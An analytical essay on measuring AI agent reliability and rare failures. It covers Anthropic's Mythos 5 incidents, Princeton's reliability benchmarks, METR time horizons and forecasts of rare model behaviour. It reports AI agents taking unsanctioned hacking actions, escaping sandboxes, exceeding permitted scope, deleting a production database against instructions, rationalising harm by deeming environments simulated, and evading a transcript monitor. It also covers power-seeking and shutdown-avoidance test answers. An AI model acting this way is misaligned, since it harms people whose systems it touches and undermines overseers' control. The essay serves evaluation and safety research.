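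OpenAI's record has a similar gap. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Readers can't tell from that count whether OpenAI's agents are more or less reliable than Anthropic's without also knowing how many tasks the agents attempted and roughly how thoroughly OpenAI searched. Comparing counts may also make a company that searches harder look less reliable, which is a problem for anyone writing incident-reporting laws.

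AISI's test has the clearest denominator. Its staff deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, a difference that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also notes. The model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Even 11% is far too high for a system with access to other people's computers.

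### Did averages hide the failures?

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it described the model's overall level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Three months later, in the simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 39%, a large difference that the earlier assessment had missed.

One explanation is that Anthropic had never run an alignment test that combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a hacking task that had no permitted solution. If a test set leaves out the condition that causes a failure, the mean, the CVaR and the worst result won't reflect that failure.

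But adding the condition would not have been enough if Anthropic had reported only an average. If the hacking exercise had made up 1% of a larger assessment, it would have added 0.82 percentage points to Mythos 5's overall failure rate and 0.39 to Opus 4.8's, a difference of less than half a point. A table of results by scenario would have shown the full 43-point difference on the exercise.

Anthropic's new scenarios provide a real example. The last two columns below are calculated from its results:

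| Model | Hacking exercise | Sandbox escape | Simulated Hugging Face attack | Mean | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% | 25% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% | 47% | 82% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% | 13% | 26% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 33% |

Mythos 5.1 looks slightly safer than Sonnet 5 by the mean but less safe by the worst scenario. Anthropic warns against using these tests to rank models precisely, because the results depend on how its automated auditor works. The reversal is therefore more useful as an example of how the two measures can disagree than as evidence of which model is safer.

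Some evidence also suggests that averages hid a warning. After the incidents, Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training records for episodes in which the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while behaving recklessly, dishonestly or destructively. About 0.025% of episodes, or one in 4,000, fit this description. They were concentrated in a subset of computer-use tasks, some of which had faults that made the intended solution unavailable. A mild version of the problem had therefore already appeared in training, under similar conditions. It would have looked negligible in an average over all training, but a breakdown by task type might have led someone to investigate.

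A good average score for reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model will rarely cause severe harm, because the score doesn't measure the damage that follows. On the biased-reasoning scale, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, compared with about 4.5 for Opus 4.7 and 4.8, although its scores varied widely. Yet in the hacking exercise it was more than twice as likely as either Opus model to take a severely harmful action.

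The claim that no test contained the condition also needs a qualification, because the incidents took place in cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model, and those evaluations accidentally contained the dangerous conditions. The transcripts recorded what happened. But a capture-the-flag exercise measures whether a model can find the flag, and Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The January incident was on record for about seven months before anyone recognised it.

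The missing condition therefore better explains why Anthropic's alignment tests gave no warning, and a tail statistic calculated from those tests would not have helped. But Anthropic could have found the problem in data it already had by counting the runs in which a model contacted a system outside the exercise.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it suspects a test, so measured failure rates would be too low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on a related behaviour, "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

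A simulated test could also overstate the danger in real use, because a model that considers an environment fake may see no harm in attacking it. In every run of Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise that included a severely harmful action, the model seemed to believe something was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the parties it met as bots or actors.

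Two invented models show how far a measured rate can be from the real one in either direction:

| | Behaves better when it suspects a test | Behaves worse when it suspects a test |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate when it suspects a test | 1% | 40% |
| Failure rate otherwise | 10% | 2% |
| Measured rate, if it suspects a test in 90% of test runs | 1.9% | 36.2% |
| Real rate, if it suspects a test in 10% of real tasks | 9.1% | 5.8% |

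The model on the left is about 19 times safer by the measured rates, but it fails more often than the other model in real use. More tests would make the measured rates more precise but no closer to the real ones, and the same would be true of a CVaR.

To correct for this, an evaluator would have to know what the model believes and whether the belief affects its behaviour, and both are hard to determine. Developers mostly look for awareness in a model's written reasoning, but Anthropic cautions that models don't always write down everything that influences them. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

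The Mythos 5 incident suggests that the model's stated belief was partly an excuse. Separate copies of the model, shown the evidence without the run's history, were much more likely to read it as coming from real systems. Clearer evidence led the model to acknowledge more risk but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the belief has little effect on the behaviour, rates from simulated tests may carry over to real systems better than the calculation above suggests.

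AISI's result supports a middle position. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of runs on the real internet, compared with 82% in Anthropic's simulation. Evaluation awareness may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests gave the model different tasks and Anthropic's auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour.

### What the developers changed

Anthropic has added the hacking exercise and two other scenarios from the replications to its standard pre-release tests. According to Mowshowitz's outline, the card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful packages. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model was less prone to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. Anthropic has also hardened its test environments and set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased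 models without safeguards.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a similar test that gives models hard or impossible tasks and checks whether they exceed their permitted scope. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. That difference is large enough to take seriously, but a developer that builds a test around a known failure may also train its next model to avoid that failure. Passing the test may then be weak evidence of how the model behaves in other conditions. Six days after publishing the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added details of which tests it had built after training. It also added to the card's limitations that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

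A more general remedy is to build tests from real use. On difficult requests taken from real use and from people who tried to provoke bad responses, OpenAI reports safer answers from GPT-6 Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol. Such requests include situations a test designer might never think of, and they may look less artificial to the model. But because OpenAI selected difficult requests, the failure rate on them is not the rate across all traffic. Readers could estimate that rate only if OpenAI also reported how common each kind of request is.

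Production traffic, like a short weather record, covers only conditions that have already occurred. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours in an environment that no customer used, so a test that replayed single customer requests would not have reproduced them. Anthropic has also tried to forecast rare behaviour from small test sets, but forecasts can also miss behaviour that arises under conditions absent from the data.

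Both companies also rely on safeguards to block harmful actions that a model attempts. Anthropic checked how its existing safeguards would have performed in the three incidents it first reported. Its cybersecurity classifiers, which screen conversations for attacks, would have blocked all three. A separate classifier, which checks an agent's actions in the coding tool Claude Code, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the internal research model's. The average of these figures, 43%, does not show that this classifier would probably have stopped two of the attacks and mostly missed the third.

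Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour, failed when the model it was checking did. It would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcripts, leaving the user's messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

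## Princeton's reliability tests of AI agents

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly test their own models in their own ways, which makes their figures hard to compare. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University gave the same tests to 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and scored each model on twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. The newest model they tested dates from May 2026, so the results do not cover Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

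The models worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline customer service representative, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database when needed. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26. This mattered for the results, because a wrong answer key makes a correct, confident agent look overconfident.

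The team also had to stop agents from cheating at GAIA, because an agent that copies the right answer every time would look both accurate and consistent. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes three leaks in the earlier setup: a file that contained the answer, a file path that revealed the benchmark's name, and websites that hosted the answers. The researchers closed all three for the final version.

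### Five attempts at the same task

The protocol runs every task five times. Besides pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, evaluators can calculate pass@k, the probability that at least one does. If attempts at a task succeed independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and a 33% chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5). Pass@5 is the relevant measure for a programmer who can test five drafts and keep one that works, while pass^5 is more relevant to an airline that needs the right answer to every refund request.

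Rabanser and colleagues use a related measure, where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly between the two. The table shows these measures for the two 90% agents from the introduction and for one that never succeeds.

| | Fails the same 10 tasks every time | Fails 50 tasks once each | Fails everything |
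|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Pass@5 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Pass^5 | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Consistency is informative only alongside accuracy, because an agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score. Something similar happened on GAIA, where Anthropic's small 2024 model Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in only 12.9% of runs but tied for the highest outcome consistency of all 15 models, at 0.84, according to Princeton's *Benchmark*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62.8% of runs and scored 0.60 for consistency.

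GPT-5.5 did better on τ-bench. The figures in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* match three runs per task rather than the protocol's five, with 62 successes in 78 runs (79.5%) and mixed results on five of the 26 tasks. This implies that it passed all three runs on 18 or 19 tasks (a pass^3 of about 70%) and at least one run on 23 or 24 (a pass@3 of about 90%). Earlier agents could be much less consistent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites τ-bench results in which agents that passed 60% of single attempts had only 25% consistency over repeated trials.

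Consistency also covers how an agent works. Across runs, agents chose similar kinds of action but in different orders, and on GAIA their use of computing resources varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

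### Faults, rephrased requests and confidence

The robustness measures divide an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy and cap the result at 1. To alter the conditions, the researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each request in the style of a hurried user, changed the format of data and tools, and made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2.

Most models performed well despite faults and new formats. Paraphrases caused more problems, especially on GAIA, where scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. But some paraphrases may change the difficulty as well as the wording. For example, one sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, and one of its paraphrases names Paris directly.

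The fault test is also milder than it sounds. In the published code, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 10.5% of faults persist through all three retries, so the agent sees an error on about 2% of its calls. The software also generates each fault independently, much as older grid studies treated power plant breakdowns. When a real service goes down for an hour, every retry fails, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that an agent would cope with such an outage.

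To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after a task how confident it was in its answer, from 0 to 100. Calibration is whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help its owner decide which answers to check.

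Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, most models would have gained little accuracy by declining the tasks they were least sure of. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modest exceptions. A company that plans to send doubtful cases to its staff should therefore check discrimination before relying on an agent's confidence.

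### How much did reliability improve?

The overall reliability index is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The table below compares three models. Its GAIA columns come from Princeton's benchmark table and *Agent*, and the others come from the GPT-5.5 page already mentioned and Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

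| | Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 62.8% | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Reliability index | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety, reported separately | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

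Rabanser and colleagues report moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, so the phrase "small improvements" describes GAIA better than τ-bench. They suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier. On τ-bench, the index rose from 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, which closed more than half of the gap to a perfect score, though this compares only two models.

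Comparing gains in the reliability index with gains in accuracy can mislead. Claude 3 Haiku failed most of its tasks but still scored about 0.7 on the index, so later models had much less room to improve on reliability than on accuracy.

Most of the improvement came from predictability, which accounts for more than four-fifths of the rise on τ-bench. The index measures it with the Brier score, based on the gap between confidence c and outcome y, where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

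predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

An agent that always reports full confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. If its accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, its predictability does too, even though it is no better at telling when it will fail. The researchers designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but predictability depends on it. GPT-5.5 is better than Claude 3 Haiku at telling its successes from its failures, so part of the gain in predictability is real.

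### A safety score that is an average

For safety, GPT-4o reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules. On τ-bench, for example, an agent must verify the customer's identity and refund the correct amount. Each violation gets a severity weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, and a run with several violations counts only the worst. The score is then

safety = 1 − probability of a violation × mean severity of violations

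GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its τ-bench runs, with a mean severity of 0.6, so its score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96.

Like expected unserved energy (EUE) on a grid, this score is an expected value, so it can't distinguish rare disasters from frequent small failures. An agent with a 1% chance of a violation of severity 1.0 scores 0.99, and so does one with a 4% chance of a violation of severity 0.25. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) would distinguish them, because the average severity in the worst 1% of runs is 1.0 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second.

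The severity weights also differ too little. The worst possible violation counts only four times as much as the mildest, so permanently deleting a customer's data would count the same as four wrong answers. Pan and colleagues describe the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, with mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. Weights that differ by at most a factor of four can't represent that distribution.

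Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their reliability index because they see violations as a tail phenomenon. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have an excellent average. The τ-bench results support their decision. Adding safety as a fourth, equally weighted component would have raised GPT-5.5's reliability from 0.89 to 0.90, even though the model broke a rule in about one run in 16. But the separate safety score is also a mean, so it too can hide a rare catastrophe. They also say they treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint, but they set no minimum score.

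Averaging across benchmarks also hides poor results on individual ones. Princeton's combined leaderboard gives Claude 3 Haiku a safety score of 0.77, the average of 0.99 on GAIA and 0.55 on τ-bench, where it broke a rule in 64% of runs. Every model scored 0.99 or 1.00 on GAIA, probably because answering questions gives an agent few opportunities to do harm.

Violations on τ-bench fell from 64% to 6%, a large enough drop to be convincing, though incorrect charges and refunds remain the most common kind. Small differences mean much less. GPT-5.5's safety score was slightly below GPT-5.2's, but this is weak evidence of the deterioration the researchers warn about, because the published rates correspond to five violations in 78 runs for GPT-5.5 and four for GPT-5.2.

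Even the full protocol of five runs per task would give only 130 runs on the 26 τ-bench tasks. A failure that occurs in one run in 1,000 would have about a 12% chance of appearing in them. An agent with a 5% chance of failing a task would pass all five runs 77% of the time and receive a perfect consistency score for that task. Running the same tasks more often would help with both problems but would not reveal a failure that only other tasks can trigger.

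That limit also affects the researchers' claim that their measures could have given early warning of real incidents. In one of their examples, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The severity score might have exposed this danger, but only if a test task had given the agent something important to delete. The researchers did not test that agent, so their claim rests on hindsight.

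### Would enough accuracy make the other measures redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that their project is unnecessary because sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. An agent that succeeds every time is perfectly consistent, and it can be certain of every answer without being wrong. The researchers accept this for perfect accuracy but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and evaluators keep writing harder ones. Until accuracy is perfect, two agents with the same score can still differ in reliability as much as the two 90% agents do.

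In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider a more practical form of the objection, that users might tolerate unpredictable failures if they became rare enough. For high-stakes work without supervision, they put the necessary accuracy at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They admit that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They reject this projection because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%, which is a reasonable guess that their data do not test.

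For consistency, the objection is stronger than the reply suggests. If an agent's mean accuracy is a, its outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so high accuracy guarantees high consistency even when it is below 100%.

Accuracy gives no similar guarantee about harm. An agent that succeeds on 99.9% of a million tasks still fails 1,000 times, and any of those failures could be severe. It can also break a rule during a task it completes, for instance by changing the right booking without checking who is calling. Separate measures are therefore most needed for safety, which the index leaves out.

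### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The research group METR's measurements of AI progress allow a second check on whether reliability lags behind capability. METR first finds out how long its tasks take skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. METR then gives the tasks to AI models and fits a curve relating success to task length. A model's headline time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

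Few people would hand over important work at those odds, so METR also reports the horizon at 80% success. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post, gives both figures for two OpenAI models from 2025. The last two rows of the table are extrapolated from those two points with a logistic curve, the type METR uses.

| Success rate | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour 32 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
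| 95% (extrapolated) | 3.6 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| 99% (extrapolated) | 35 seconds | 29 seconds |

GPT-5's horizon is about 50% longer than o3's at the headline reliability level but only 25% longer at 80% reliability. On the extrapolated curves, the advantage disappears by 99%. This agrees with the Princeton finding that capability can grow faster than reliability, although the accuracy of the extrapolated figures depends on the assumed curve.

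Newer models have improved quickly at the stricter 80% level too. gentic.news (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached an 80% horizon of three to four hours in late May 2026, about seven months earlier than leading forecasters expected. If the figure is right, the 80% horizon grew seven- to tenfold in less than a year after GPT-5. That is evidence against any general claim that reliability has stalled.

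However, 80% success still means one failure in five. In the terms used for power grids, moving from 50% to 80% tightens the standard but keeps the same metric (pass or fail) and the same risk measure (the mean). A time horizon therefore doesn't show the pattern or severity of failures.

METR would also find it hard to measure horizons at much higher success rates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) used a test set of only about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours. The margin of error was often a factor of two in each direction, and the results were sensitive to the choice of a logistic curve. At 99% success, 100 tasks of similar length would produce one failure on average, so a direct measurement would need several hundred tasks at each length.

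## Anthropic's forecasts of rare model behaviour

Measuring a failure that occurs once in a million queries would take millions of test queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to avoid running that many by extrapolating from fewer. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, measured how close each test query came to causing a failure. They then worked out how much closer the worst queries come as the number of queries grows, and extended the trend to the number expected in a deployment. The method therefore uses near misses, which the Texas reliability criteria do not count.

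The study dates from February 2025 and covers Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which are now several generations old. Other researchers have since tested its assumptions on newer models and on real users' prompts, with mixed results.

### From one query to a deployment

A model that refuses a query once may give a harmful answer if the query is repeated a thousand times. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it makes a model produce a specified behaviour. If the behaviour appears in 3 of 1,000 samples, the estimated probability is 0.003, and a test that ran the query once would almost certainly miss the behaviour.

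Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk for a deployment of n queries, whose elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ:

worst-query risk = the largest of p₁, …, pₙ

behaviour frequency = share of queries with p above a threshold τ

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Worst-query risk is how often the most effective query produces the behaviour, which matters if an attacker can find that query and repeat it. Behaviour frequency is the number of queries that produce the behaviour routinely, for instance more than half the time. Aggregate risk is the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once when each query runs once.

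The three measures can differ widely. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.0001, the worst-query risk is only 0.0001 and no query comes near a threshold of 0.5, but the aggregate risk is 63%, which a developer looking only for individually dangerous queries would miss. Like loss-of-load expectation (LOLE), the three measures don't account for how much harm each failure does.

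### Extending a straight line

The method first converts each elicitation probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability of 0.001 becomes −1.93, and a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.37. Every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so a line drawn through the scores can't predict a probability outside that range.

The survival function S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the highest values from many different distributions settle into one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow the Gumbel form, in which the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at high scores:

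log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test set. Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. At that score S equals 1/n, so

−log n = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

The paper prints the last line with log n − b, which doesn't follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the plus sign. The final step turns the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

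Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has p = 0.001, and ψ rises by 0.2 for each unit of log n on the fitted line. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 queries adds log 100, or 4.605, to log n, so ψ rises by 0.92, from −1.93 to −1.01. The worst of the 100,000 queries would then have p = 0.064, 64 times the original value. With the sign as printed, the formula would give p = 0.99 for the original 1,000 queries, so the error is probably a misprint and not a fault in the experiments.

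The forecast depends heavily on the slope:

| Number of queries | Slope 0.1 | Slope 0.2 | Slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.013 | 0.064 | 0.18 |
| 1 million | 0.031 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 1 billion | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

The same line gives the behaviour frequency. At a slope of 0.2, p reaches 0.5 when n is about 98 million, so about one query in 98 million would produce the behaviour more than half the time. To estimate aggregate risk, the researchers simulate a deployment by drawing elicitation probabilities at random, with ordinary values from the test data and extreme values from the line.

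Even if known exactly, Q(n) also understates the worst-query risk more often than not. In n independent queries, the chance that at least one exceeds Q(n) is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%.

### Forecasts of dangerous instructions

The main experiments concern requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, the researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without refusing to write 100,000 queries, then removed any that gave away the answer. They drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the worst query in its deployment set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each.

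The researchers' baseline, which they call the log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all of the test scores, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast of the extremes. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, where an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
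| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail method is clearly better, especially for behaviour frequency, where a modest error in the tail causes a huge error in the estimate of how often a threshold is crossed. But an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude still means the forecast is off by a factor of about 50.

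In the paper's best-known result, 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 fell within a factor of ten of the truth, but across all settings the share was 72%. If that 72% and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. A developer who relied on the 72% alone would underestimate how large the errors can be.

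Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal method did so 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as unbiased. But a perfect value of Q(n) would fall below the worst-query risk 63% of the time, so the Gumbel-tail forecasts are more cautious than the comparison with 50% suggests.

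Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate in a single pass. A model can give the same information in many other words, so the true risk is higher. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to each query 100 or 500 times and checked whether they contained a key term. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5, although these deployments had at most 10,000 queries. In the cases a developer would most want to know about, where no test query succeeded more than half the time but a deployment query did, the forecast gave warning 75% of the time.

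### Power-seeking answers and red-teaming

Jones and colleagues also studied behaviour that no attacker is trying to cause. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a job such as legal or medical assistance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-option questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Here each system prompt counts as a query, and its elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks the misaligned option.

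For the worst system prompt on each question, the Gumbel-tail method's forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. Its advantage was much smaller in the cases where a developer needs a forecast, those where no prompt in the test set had pushed the model above 50%. The errors there were 0.14 and 0.18. When the researchers averaged or otherwise combined answers over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. For behaviour frequency, the Gumbel-tail method was far more accurate, with an average error of 1.05 powers of ten against 4.10.

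The researchers caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work. None of the experiments involved long agent runs like those in the 2026 incidents, where the danger depended on what the model found during the run.

The last application was to automated red-teaming, in which one model writes attacks on another. For a fixed budget, a red team could run many queries on Claude 3.5 Haiku or 10 to 100 times fewer on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. The forecasts are useful for a red team, which loses little by choosing wrongly between similar options, but a developer deciding whether to release a model would want higher accuracy.

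Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives the 86% and 79% figures but not the 72% and 63%. It also describes calculating risks for millions of queries from a few thousand tests. The experiments tested forecasts only up to about three powers of ten beyond the test set, because checking larger ones would have meant generating millions of queries. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would span six powers of ten, and the line may not stay straight over the untested half.

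### Curved tails and missing kinds of query

Jones and colleagues argued for a straight line partly by analogy, noting that language models improve predictably with more training and suggesting that searching through more queries might work similarly. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, offers some indirect support from the toxicity of four open models' answers to 30,000 prompts. After a transformation similar in purpose to ψ, the estimates of tail shape ranged from −0.18 to almost 0, the value that corresponds to the Gumbel form. For two of the models, however, the margin of error excluded 0. Their tails were lighter than the Gumbel form, so a straight line would overestimate their risk.

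Zhou also found that small samples can mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to change its tail shape by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot used the 100 highest scores, ten times as many as Jones and colleagues use. Their method needs less data because it assumes the shape and estimates only the line, but ten points are too few to show if the assumption is wrong. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that all such methods rely on a small part of the sample, so a test set of 1,000 queries contains much less information about the tail than its size suggests.

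Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast more directly. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven open models they tried. In an example chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The test and deployment prompts came from the same pool, so a change in users cannot explain the result.

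They trace the errors to three sources. The first is noise, because the highest few scores vary from sample to sample. The usual way of assigning ranks to those scores also tends to make forecasts too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues mostly overestimated. The second is curvature, since a tail that bends away from the line can make the forecast too high or too low. The third is a rare kind of query that the test set lacks, which always makes the forecast too low.

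A test set can easily lack the worst queries. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which a model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts are unusually effective attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has roughly an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. The ten highest test scores therefore usually all come from weaker attacks, and a line fitted to them does not describe the part of the distribution that contains the most effective ones.

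To reduce forecast error, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tuned a small model so that its worst scores would fall on the line, which cut the squared forecast error in the password game by a factor of about 60. A gentler form of training improved the forecasts for the toxic prompts about threefold. The idea is promising, but the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that training against a risk score can lower the score without making the model safer.

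Other researchers have improved the forecast's inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* replaces the chance of one fixed harmful sentence with an efficient estimate of the chance of any harmful answer to a given prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its estimates for individual queries could also be used as inputs. Neither method adds kinds of query missing from the test set.

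### When users and attackers change

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Grid planners make a similar assumption when they rely on past weather data. The climate shifts slowly, and planners can correct for some of the change. User behaviour may change faster, and attackers choose their queries to make the model fail.

The evidence on ordinary users is fairly encouraging. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had new OpenAI models write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations. To a model, these conversations look much less like tests than most evaluations do. They used the share of replies showing each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often it would occur after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate in real use. The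 worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

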